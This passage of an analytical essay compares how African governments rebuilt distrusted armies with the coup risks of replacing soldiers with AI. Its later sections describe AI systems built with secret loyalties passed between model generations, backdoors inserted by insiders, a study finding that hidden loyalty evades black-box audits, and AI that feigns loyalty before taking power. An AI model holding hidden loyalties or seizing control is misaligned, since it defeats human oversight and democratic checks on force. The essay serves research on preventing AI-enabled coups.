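But Nyerere kept the African officers. One of them, Mirisho Sarakikya, had helped calm the second battalion and became the new army's first commander. This was nearly the opposite of the restackings that Harkness describes, because soldiers from the ranks lost their places, while the African officers, who were best able to organise a coup, stood to gain because they could expect to take over from the British.

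Tanganyika then had no working army for almost eight months. British troops guarded the country at first, but Nyerere worried about depending on a power involved in the Cold War. In February, NZPA-Reuter's *Soldiers Now Unwelcome* reported that the Organisation of African Unity had set up a committee to consider replacing the British troops with Africans. Nigerian soldiers took over later that year, as *The Soldier and the State in East Africa* notes. On 12 September the first 1,000 recruits, drawn from the party's youth league, paraded before Nyerere. The league could not supply enough men, so the government soon recalled some of the soldiers it had sent home.

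Nyerere started recruiting his new army only after the marines had disarmed the old one. When Obote later planned a similar party army in Uganda, his existing soldiers still had their weapons.

That explains Nyerere's survival in 1964 better than Tanzania's stability in the decades that followed. Lindemann (2010), in *Civilian control of the military in Tanzania and Zambia*, credits the later stability to balanced recruitment, party control and patronage. Soldiers had to join the ruling party and spent up to a quarter of their training on political study. A citizens' militia, which had 100,000 members by the mid-1980s, answered to the party and counterbalanced the army. Officers also got seats in parliament and jobs running regions and districts. Between 1970 and 1990, the military's share of the national budget rose from 4 to 14 per cent, while education's share fell from 14 to 4 per cent.

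Some Tanzanian officers plotted against the government in 1969 and again in 1982–83, but few of their colleagues joined them. *Tanzania*, a study of civil-military relations there, also reports that none of the country's more than 125 ethnic groups can dominate the others. Nyerere therefore had less reason than many rulers to fear an ethnic faction in the army, however he rebuilt it.

### Zambia takes fifteen years

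Zambia's colonial regiment had recruited from twelve of the country's 73 ethnic groups, spread across every region. Kenneth Kaunda, president from independence in 1964, also had friends among its African officers, some of whom had secretly warned his movement of colonial crackdowns. He introduced quotas so that each unit had soldiers from every province, and he posted men away from their home areas. Between 1976 and 1991 the commanders of the armed services came from all five main language groups. Lindemann could not get figures for the whole officer corps, so the evidence for balance is strongest for the top commanders.

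The officers Kaunda replaced were British and left through an early retirement scheme. Before they left, Zambians worked beside them in extra posts, which gave the government time to judge the Zambians' ability and loyalty. In 1972 British officers warned Kaunda that dismissing all the remaining foreigners too quickly might cause a coup, as in Ghana. These officers had an interest in keeping their jobs, but Kaunda accepted the warning and let the foreigners' contracts run until 1979. The departing officers could go home, and Kaunda did not have to purge Zambians to make room for other Zambians.

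Lindemann counts three failed coup attempts. In October 1980 businessmen who disliked Kaunda's economic policies plotted with a few officers, and loyal troops arrested them after a short gun battle. In June 1990, after food riots, Lieutenant Mwamba Luchembe held the national radio station for several hours and announced that the army had taken over. In October 1997 a Captain Lungu, who called himself "Captain Solo", did much the same.

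Most of the 1980 plotters were Bemba speakers, and Nyanja speakers seem to have been prominent in 1997, but neither group won much support from fellow speakers in the army. Lindemann argues that this was because every group already had a share of power. He also thinks officers from different groups watched one another. Both explanations are reasonable, but they rest partly on interviews with former ministers and generals, who had an interest in praising the system they had run.

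The 1997 attempt somewhat resembles the coups in Harkness's theory. Kaunda's party had lost power in 1991, and the plotters seem to have been Kaunda supporters angry about losing their places in the army. But they rebelled after their dismissal, when they had few troops, and loyal soldiers quickly arrested them.

Surveillance may explain some of Zambia's record. Under Kaunda, military intelligence had agents at every level of the army and helped uncover the 1980 plot. *Civil control of the military in Zambia* (Haantobolo, 2009) examines the use of coercion as well as consent to control the army. Lindemann replies that after 1991 the intelligence service shrank, political education ended and defence spending fell sharply, yet no coup succeeded. Balanced appointments continued throughout. But after 1991 senior officers also gained new income from corrupt deals and well-paid peacekeeping work,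 so balance was not the only thing keeping them content.

### South Africa keeps its old officers

In April 1994, as apartheid ended, South Africa combined seven forces into the South African National Defence Force (SANDF). These were the white-led army of the old government, the forces of four "homelands" that it had created for black South Africans, and two guerrilla armies. The larger guerrilla army, uMkhonto we Sizwe (MK), belonged to the African National Congress, which had just won the election. The smaller was the Azanian People's Liberation Army (APLA).

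South Africa's old army could have stopped the transition, so the negotiators accommodated it. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading figure on the liberation side, proposed that a new government take account of existing contracts or retirement compensation for officials, including soldiers. General Georg Meiring, who had commanded the old force, became the first head of the new one. Mashike, who studied what happened to the former guerrillas, writes that the authorities treated soldiers from the old army and the homelands as already qualified, while the guerrillas had to take extra training for their ranks.

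The guerrillas' own lists had about 35,000 names, but according to The Citizen's *Defence force integration was ‘not perfect’*, only 15,416 people reported for integration, and about 4,000 of them chose to leave. In August 1995 the SANDF planned to demobilise about 10,000 former guerrillas for R225 million, an average of R22,500 each. *The last battle for former MK soldiers* (Fritz and Rossouw, 1996) reported payments to MK members of R12,734 to R42,058, depending on length of service. A 1996 law also provided pensions for people who had been unable to save for their own.

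The best-documented payments therefore went to members of the winning side. Almost 1,700 former guerrillas became officers, and eleven became generals, according to *Reintegration*, part of the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database on peace agreements. But they made up only about a tenth of the regular officers, so an officer from the old army did not have to assume that a former enemy would take his job.

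The force was too large to keep, and in 1995 the defence minister announced that it would shrink from 135,000 members to 75,000 by 1999. This threatened far more people than the arrival of the guerrillas had. But the cuts applied to every part of the force, and a working group with representatives from all the original armies oversaw them, so a white officer could not tell from his origins alone that he would have to leave.

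A British advisory team also supervised the merger, though it could not have defeated a rebellion. Distrust remained, and in 1998 Meiring gave President Nelson Mandela an intelligence report alleging that black officers and politicians were planning a coup. A judicial inquiry found the report baseless, Meiring retired early, and Siphiwe Nyanda, a former MK commander, replaced him. The new force had existed for four years by then, and Meiring's departure caused no rebellion.

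### Burundi's quotas and the coup of 2015

Burundi's attempt was riskier because many officers of the old army would actually lose their posts. About 85 per cent of the population is Hutu, but Tutsi officers led the army, and the three presidents who ruled from 1966 to 1993 had all taken power in coups. In October 1993 soldiers killed Melchior Ndadaye, the first elected Hutu president, just over three months after he took office, and a long civil war followed.

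A peace agreement signed in Arusha in 2000 promised Hutu and Tutsi equal shares of Burundi's army. In 2003 the main Hutu rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, also won the right to 40 per cent of command posts. Between 2004 and 2008, according to International Crisis Group's *Burundi* (2017), 41,000 members of the old army and 15,500 former rebels left. Together they numbered more than twice the new army's planned strength of 25,000.

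Young officers of the old army received 300 euros and three months' wages, so the money can hardly explain why most of them left peacefully. They were not powerless either, since many demobilised fighters kept their weapons. The guarantees probably mattered more. The law reserved half the army for Tutsi. The United Nations and South Africa were among the guarantors of the peace agreement, and UN peacekeepers were in the country from 2004 to 2006. Officers did not have to rely only on a Hutu president's word, so the commitment problem was less severe than in 1993.

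Those who stayed soon had another reason to be content. In 2007 Burundi joined the African Union's mission in Somalia, where its soldiers earned $500 to $600 a month after deductions, compared with about $40 in Burundi. The government suspended a further round of cuts, and within ten years nearly every soldier had served in Somalia.

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies reported before the 2015 coup that ethnic prejudice in the army had fallen dramatically within three years. Soldiers later gave Crisis Group a less favorable account, and one said, "We told our foreign partners what they wanted to hear." They said that former rebels and officers of the old army drank in different places, and that the older officers resented how fast the former rebels rose. The former rebels had also built their own chain of command, which bypassed the official one and led to the presidency.

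In April 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza announced that he would seek a third term. On 13 May, while he was in Tanzania, officers tried to overthrow him. Their leader, Godefroid Niyombare, was a former Hutu rebel whom Nkurunziza had dismissed as intelligence chief three months earlier. One of his main partners, Cyrille Ndayirukiye, came from the old army, so they were not defending one ethnic group's posts. Crisis Group suggests that serving together may have helped such former enemies form an alliance, which complicates Lindemann's idea that officers in a mixed army keep one another from plotting.

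Loyal troops defeated the coup, and a purge followed. Digital Journal reported that about 150 members of the battalion accused of leading the coup were in jail and that perhaps 300 more had fled with their weapons. Officers of the old army said the government was arresting only them. According to Taipei Times (2015), the army's spokesman said it was arresting only suspected plotters. Over the next two years, officers on both sides were killed, including former Hutu rebels who had opposed the third term.

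According to Crisis Group, between 600 and 2,000 soldiers deserted, and some joined a new rebel group. At the end of 2016 the government forced 300 soldiers of the old army, mostly Tutsi, to retire. It also cut the Tutsi quota for new recruits from half to 40 per cent. The original law did not say how long equal shares would last. This ethnic restacking came after the coup attempt and did not bring down Nkurunziza, who remained in office until his death in 2020. The police, the intelligence service and a core of former rebel officers stayed largely loyal to him.

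### What protected each government

| | Who left | How quickly | What they received | Outside protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | Nearly all ordinary soldiers | Days; a new army began eight months later | Fares home and unpaid wages | British, then Nigerian troops |
| Zambia | British officers | Fifteen years | Early retirement scheme | No separate foreign force |
| South Africa | Former guerrillas first, then a planned cut across the force | 1994–99 | Lump sums for former guerrillas | British advisers only |
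| Burundi | 41,000 from the old army, 15,500 former rebels | 2004–08 | €300 and three months' wages for young officers | UN peacekeepers and foreign guarantors |

Zambia is the best example of a government that did not have to exclude its own officers. South Africa's old officers also kept their places at first, and later cuts did not fall on one group alone. Tanganyika's government excluded almost everyone in the ranks, but these soldiers could not fight back because foreign marines had disarmed them. The marines then protected the country while it had no army. Burundi's old soldiers could still have fought, so foreign guarantees and a reserved share of the army more likely explain its government's survival.

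Senegal is harder to classify. Its army recruited broadly, but French troops stayed from independence in 1960 until July 2025. When the president, Léopold Senghor, and his prime minister fell out in December 1962, Senegalese paratroopers sided with Senghor, and the French did not have to fight. The garrison may have discouraged later plots, as French forces may have done in Cameroon, or few officers may have wanted to plot.

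These cases suggest that replacing soldiers is safest when the old soldiers disarm before the government starts building the new force, or when someone other than the ruler can enforce the promises made to them. Paying them well may help, but the payments in Tanganyika and Burundi were small.

These countries are on the list because their governments survived, so they can't establish a rule. If 30 governments had recruited from every ethnic group and ten had fallen anyway, we could still pick five of the 20 that survived and find broad recruitment in all five. Governments that fell often had some of the same protections. British troops put down Uganda's mutiny in the same week as Tanganyika's, but Amin overthrew Obote seven years later. Yusuf Lule lost office in Uganda largely because he wanted an ethnically balanced army. Kenya kept its mutinous army after 1964 and still avoided a successful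 coup, so disbanding the old force may not have been necessary.

Survival can also be temporary. Lindemann listed Zimbabwe and Gabon among the countries without a successful coup, but soldiers later removed their presidents, in 2017 and 2023. Broad recruitment has wider support in Harkness's twenty-year totals, which were much lower for inclusive rulers than for those who restacked. Those totals do not separate governments that first disarmed their soldiers or had foreign troops protecting the government, so the evidence for these two methods comes mainly from individual cases.

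## What the pattern implies for replacing soldiers with AI systems

No government has yet replaced its army with AI systems, so the African cases are only an analogy. In both situations, a ruler replaces an armed force he distrusts with one he trusts more, while the old force still has its weapons. But AI systems have no ethnic group, career or home district expecting favours. How far the pattern applies to them depends on which of these traits helped provoke the coups.

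### How far armed forces have automated

The best figures come from Ukraine. Machines increasingly hold the front line there, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026).

Ukraine's ground robots are used mostly for transport. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat made up only 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks in one assault brigade, while another regiment moved up to 90 per cent of its deliveries by robot. Some robots do fight. In July an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. Software helped to aim the gun, but a person operated it remotely and could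 have declined to fire. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger attack that autumn, which Russian drones defeated.

The United States is reorganising its forces around such machines. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Setting up such a command requires legislation.

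Military headquarters have also started using AI. The AI model Claude was reportedly involved in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the war with Iran, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. It is hard to say how much of this counts as automation, because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. But so far robots have clearly replaced only drivers, porters and stretcher-bearers, and not officers.

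### The argument that AI could make coups easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. The machines now hauling ammunition in Ukraine are far less capable.

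Even dictators need people to drive the tanks and arrest the judges, and those people can refuse. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems could give the new force a singular loyalty, meaning it would obey one person or a small group above the law and the chain of command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same possibility for a dictator who builds an automated army and police force to put down uprisings.

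Forethought argues that this could happen even in a country with courts and a parliament, because the head of state often commands the armed forces already, so demanding obedient machines would look legitimate. In one of its scenarios, a government rushes robots into service during a crisis. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson said in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that current American law might allow military robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

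An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the army that bought it while working for somebody else. On this argument, the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company who has already replaced its engineers with obedient AI. He could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until a later generation was running the army's robots. In a small experiment on hidden loyalty, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testers who could only question a model mostly missed its loyalty, while checks of its training data caught it.

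Someone with sole access to the most capable AI might not need the army to automate. He could use the AI to design weapons and build a private force, or to hack whatever machines the army already had.

The claim about refusal has the best evidence behind it. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders refused orders, which Forethought says probably prevented something much worse. The claim that armies will hand over so much control is more speculative. Davidson and his co-authors expect armies to be cautious, but think that competition with rivals could override the caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and has strong reasons to move quickly, is some evidence for the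 competitive pressure, but not for whether an army would give up control over who commands the machines.

### Two dangers on either side of the transition

Harkness describes the risks while a ruler is replacing an army, whereas the argument about AI coups is mostly about the risks after he has finished. Neither is a test of how officers would behave if machines were about to take their posts. The rest of the comparison is inference from the African cases, except where a source is named.

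While AI systems are replacing soldiers, officers may overthrow the government to save themselves. Once the replacement is complete, there may be nobody left who can stop the ruler. It is hard to reduce both dangers at once, because officers who are strong enough to refuse an illegal order are also strong enough to seize power.

Refusing orders is different from seizing power, and the South Korean commanders did not try to govern. But the two can look alike to a ruler, since both depend on officers whom the troops will follow. Fear of a coup also gives a ruler a respectable-sounding reason to remove the people who might refuse.

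The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* connects autonomous weapons to the old practice of recruiting enforcers from a different ethnic group so that they will treat the population more harshly. Machines would have no relatives in the crowd and could be built to obey the ruler, so they could in principle serve both Lugard's purpose and that of the rulers after independence.

Several readers of the post objected that robots cannot make a government legitimate. They argued that a hostile population can sabotage mines and factories, and that a ruler who is unwilling to kill or expel it still needs its cooperation. Others replied that this matters less once robots also do the mining and manufacturing. The objection seems right for any country where people still do most of the work, since they could refuse to cooperate even if the army were automated. Davidson makes a related point on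 AXRP about Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular across society that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one.

### Who would lose their posts, and when they could act

Harkness's mechanism depends on officers expecting to lose their posts. On present trends, AI systems would replace enlisted soldiers first, and they seldom lead coups. But they do mutiny, and they can cause trouble after they leave the army. Jobless veterans and sergeants overthrew Olympio, so a government that dismissed 50,000 trained infantrymen within a year would have reason to worry about them even if every officer were content.

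Officers would be at risk later. An army with fewer soldiers might need fewer officers. Or the ruler might command the machines directly, leaving a colonel with his rank and salary but nothing to command. The second change would be easier for a ruler to make quietly.

African officers learned of their rulers' plans from promotion lists and new barracks. An officer facing automation could read budgets and procurement plans, and in the United States he could read about the deadlines in the press. He would see the robots arrive, but he might not know who could override his orders to them, which is the decisive information and harder to find. If he suspected a hidden override, he could not easily rule it out, and the government could not easily prove that there was none. This is the same commitment problem that arises when a ruler cannot make his promises credible, except that the doubt is now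 about computer code.

He might also lose the ability to act before he lost his post. If half of his soldiers were machines that logged every order and reported unusual ones, he would find it much harder to keep a plan secret. Forethought argues that AI systems in general are easier to audit than people because they create records automatically. It presents this as a way to help legislatures, but a ruler could use the same records to catch plotters, or officers who had merely decided to disobey.

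The transition period could end long before the machines outnumbered the soldiers. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it already has. Most of them want to be on the winning side and avoid bloodshed, so they wait, which is why plotters try to seize the radio station. On AXRP, Davidson reasons that a force with 10 per cent of the army's machines could take power if the other 90 per cent were set to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

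Such a bluff would also be less likely to work against machine guards. Human guards at a palace may surrender when they hear on the radio that the president has fallen, but machines with a standing order to defend the building would go on defending it. Plotters would have to destroy them, jam them or take control of them, and a few hundred determined men might no longer be enough. If so, the officers' best chance would come before the first capable machine unit took over guard duty in the capital. Officers who understood this would have reason to act early, perhaps when only a few per cent of the army had been automated.

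### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Without an ethnic divide, officers cannot easily tell who will be dismissed and who else has reason to be afraid. With automation, they might be able to judge by branch of the army, since infantry officers could expect to be dismissed before drone specialists. But members of a branch have not usually grown up together, and plotters in Nigeria relied on old classmates and a shared language.

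Soldiers can also fear replacement when ethnicity plays no part, as the case of Ghana's guard regiment suggests. Threatening every soldier's post could even be more dangerous for the ruler in one respect. When he restacks an army along ethnic lines, soldiers from his own group stand to gain and will often fight for him. If machines are going to take every post, his only such allies among the officers are those he puts in charge of the machines.

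The officers Harkness studied could lose far more than a salary if they were dismissed, but a colonel in a rich democracy would get a pension and could probably find another job. Davidson also says on AXRP that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. A coup by threatened officers is therefore most likely in countries that already have coups. Replacing soldiers who could refuse a ruler's orders would matter most where the possibility of refusal is now a strong check on rulers, which includes democracies that have never had a coup.

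If a ruler replaces the ranks with machines but leaves officers in command of them, Harkness's mechanism may never start. But he also removes the lower-ranking soldiers who sometimes foil a coup. At Malire barracks, corporals broke out the armoured cars after their commander had locked up the keys. Machines would have carried out a commander's order, whoever it served. Bidochko reports that, according to Ukrainian officers, ground robots cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. That is sensible in a war, but in a country with a restless army it would give captains and majors more independent firepower.

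Machines differ most from co-ethnic soldiers in how fast a ruler could build up a force. Training a battalion commander takes well over a decade and nobody can do it in secret, while copying software takes minutes. Manufacturing weapons is slower and easier to see, but Forethought argues that AI could eventually design and make them with hardly any human workers to notice or object. A head of state might also abuse the procurement system to build a personal guard.

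It would be simpler for a government to buy its robots openly, for a good reason such as defending a border, and later change whom they obey. This would need no hidden factory, and officers would not notice the change because, unlike ethnic favoritism, a change of permissions does not show up on a promotion list.

On the other hand, machines would leave the ruler dependent on suppliers and technicians to repair the robots, update the software and keep the data links working. Ahidjo depended similarly on French troops, and France could have abandoned him. An engineer who refused to install an update would be checking the ruler's power as soldiers do now, but with far fewer people to share the risk.

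Technicians could also take control themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions inserted by insiders among the ways to capture an automated force, and notes that a successful cyberattack can give the attacker the victim's weapons. Nobody could have captured Nkrumah's guard regiment that way. A ruler who saw this danger would be tempted to replace the technicians too, either with AI or with people he trusted personally. The technicians would then be in the position of the West Nile officers in 1970, still inside the institution but able to see that they would soon be out of it. They might be able to seize control even though they commanded no battalions.

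Finally, AI systems might not obey whoever deployed them. Shared ethnicity was a poor guarantee of soldiers' obedience, as Amin found when Arube, a fellow Kakwa, became a threat. Training AI systems to obey can also fail, though in different ways. Forethought raises the possibility that someone stages a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal to him, and that these systems later take power for themselves.

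Human soldiers' loyalty usually fails unevenly, with some officers joining the plot and others hesitating. Copies of one AI system would probably share the same flaw and fail together. The ruler could lose his whole army in an afternoon, but knowing that might also make him reluctant to dismiss his human soldiers.

### A gradual replacement

The made-up values from the earlier example of an officer's decision can show how pace matters. In that example, a coup with a 60 per cent chance of success was worth 3.2.

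Suppose a government announces that machines will take over a tenth of all officers' posts at the end of each year for ten years, and that each year in a post is worth 1 to an officer. If nobody knows the order in which posts will be replaced, an officer can expect to keep his for 5.5 years. Those years are worth more to him than a coup, so he stays loyal even though he is certain to be replaced eventually.

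If the government publishes the order in which it will replace officers, those due to go in the first three years will know that their posts are worth 1, 2 or 3, all less than the 3.2 they could expect from a coup. They would prefer a coup, and they make up three-tenths of the corps. The African rulers effectively published the order, because everyone knew which ethnic group would go first.

What happens later depends on who commands the machines. In the table, the officers' chance of success falls by five percentage points a year if the machines obey only the ruler, and stays at 60 per cent if officers keep commanding them.

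| Years into the plan | Expected value of staying loyal | Value of a coup if machines obey only the ruler | Value of a coup if officers command the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −1.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | −3.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | −5.6 | 3.2 |

If the machines obey only the ruler, the officers never have a good moment to strike, because each year they have less to protect and less to fight with. This outcome should worry everyone else, because the ruler completes the transition without a coup and ends up with a force that has no soldiers who could refuse to serve. If officers command the machines, the danger of a coup comes in the second half of the plan, once the remaining posts are worth less than 3.2.

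The example assumes that officers compare only these values and that the new machines work. It also leaves out officers who would resist on principle. In the ruler's version of the plan, those officers would have to resist in the first few years, when the threat to the constitution still looked remote.

### A sudden replacement

A president might instead prepare a robot force in secret and plan to dismiss the army's commanders on the night it is ready. If the officers learn of the plan only that night, a coup might have a 20 per cent chance of success. It would be worth −5.6 to them, so they would not attempt it. If they learn six months earlier, they would have a 60 per cent chance of success and be certain to lose their posts if they did nothing, so they would attempt a coup.

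The president therefore depends on keeping the plan secret. If 500 engineers, officials and suppliers know enough to give it away, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 63 per cent. If the resulting coup has a 60 per cent chance of success, the president has about a 38 per cent chance of losing power. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance of a leak falls to about 10 per cent and the chance of losing power to about 6 per cent.

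Nobody knows the real probabilities, and one frightened engineer may well talk to another. Still, the calculation shows that people who work on a secret army are a check on it even if they aren't soldiers, so automating the design and manufacture of weapons matters separately from automating the soldiers.

A false alarm could be nearly as dangerous as a real leak. In Abeokuta in 1966, soldiers who misread a precaution as an attack started killing their officers. A government testing robots near its own capital might set off similar violence, perhaps even if it explained what the robots were for.

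### Machines that follow the law

The most direct safeguard is to build military AI that refuses illegal orders. Forethought recommends training such systems to obey the law and having independent groups test them in a wide range of situations before an army uses them. If this worked, the systems would refuse some of the orders that human soldiers would have refused.

Coups often happen when people disagree about what the law requires. In Sierra Leone in March 1967, Margai and Stevens both claimed to have won the election, and it is unclear whom a law-following robot should have obeyed. A ruler can also change the law beforehand, or use AI to write a legal argument that a machine will accept. If a committee decides hard cases, it could use that power to stage a coup itself, as Davidson and his co-authors recognise.

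They reply that developers should search for as many difficult cases as possible in advance and choose rules that seldom fail badly. They also suggest a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave uprisings to human soldiers. The ban is fairly simple, and it would preserve a human army for the task where refusal matters most. It would also keep officers who could stage a coup, but that seems an acceptable risk. An off-switch raises the old question of who controls it, since whoever can disable the army can also help overthrow the government.

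### Several suppliers and shared command

Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several independent developers, so that one company's hidden loyalty or faulty code cannot decide the outcome. The suppliers would have to be independent at every level, because three robot makers that use the same underlying AI model would amount to one supplier for this purpose.

Even real independence between suppliers may protect less than it appears to. If three suppliers each provide a third of the machines, a single compromised supplier controls far more than the 10 per cent in Davidson's example. The other two-thirds help only if they resist, and machines built to fight other units of their own army could turn a coup into a civil war, as parallel forces of human soldiers can.

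Dividing command deals with the problem more directly. Using a large group of machines could require approval from several officials, or each officer could control only a small group, so that a president would still have to persuade many people. Officers would also keep real posts, which would give them less reason to strike first. Forethought's 2026 policy paper adds geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a set area.

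However, a ruler can defeat the scheme if he appoints the officials himself. If five people must approve an order and the president picks all five, he can choose them for personal loyalty, as Obote and Margai chose officers. This would be ethnic stacking on a much smaller scale, and it would be quicker because five posts are easier to fill than a battalion. Different bodies, such as a legislature or a court, need to appoint the approvers, and the president must not be able to dismiss them on his own.

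### Legislative oversight

American rules on autonomous weapons rest largely on a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would turn much of it into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down, and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would also have to track failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version was still the committee's text.

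Most of these provisions guard against machines that malfunction or that nobody can control, but singularly loyal machines could carry out a coup while working properly and under their commander's control. A robot that did exactly what its commander ordered, recorded every target and shut down on request could meet those requirements while surrounding a parliament. Its records would be useful after the coup only if someone were still free to examine them. The draft also requires weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict and department policy, but limits on how much autonomous force one person may command would address the danger of a coup more directly.

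Oversight also depends on access and staff. Forethought points out that much military work is secret, that legislatures often lack expertise, and that AI companies may be unable to see how governments use their systems. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office that tests its weapons by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Vincent reports that, according to the memo on the new command, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

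These are reasons to strengthen oversight rather than abandon it. Unlike threatened officers, legislators can object to a plan without moving troops. If officers believed that a legislature would find and block a personal army, they would have less reason to act themselves. Making a plan public carries some risk, because officers also learn what is coming. But a public plan with credible guarantees for the people it affects is probably still safer than a secret one that leaks.

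### Replacing soldiers in stages

The methods of governments that rebuilt their armies and survived suggest some ways to manage the change. Disarming the old force first, as Tanganyika did, would leave a country without an army for months, and few governments would accept that unless an ally were willing to defend them. Zambia's approach looks more practical. A government could wait for officers to retire at the normal age and only then give their posts to machines.

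A government could also train officers for the new work. According to Vincent, the Pentagon memo set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for giving the armed services direction on career fields in robotics. The memo was meant to build the new command rather than to reassure officers, but an infantry captain who can become a robotics officer has less to fear from robots. Retraining helps only while the army still needs human robotics officers.

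Replacing soldiers slowly puts a country at a disadvantage if a rival moves faster. Forethought favours safeguards that do not reduce military strength much, because a democracy also has to survive its foreign enemies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control of their forces too. Such an agreement would ease the pressure on every country to move quickly, but it would be difficult to verify, since a robot with a human commander can look the same from outside as one without.

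Replacing soldiers slowly is also not enough by itself. If every weapon ended up obeying one office, a thirty-year plan would have the same result as a five-year plan, with less resistance along the way. To keep soldiers' ability to refuse orders as a check, a government would have to decide in advance where to stop, and leave enough force under people who could refuse. It is hard to estimate how much is enough. Past coups needed only a few hundred soldiers because most of the others stayed in barracks, and a human reserve that did the same would not stop a coup carried out with machines.
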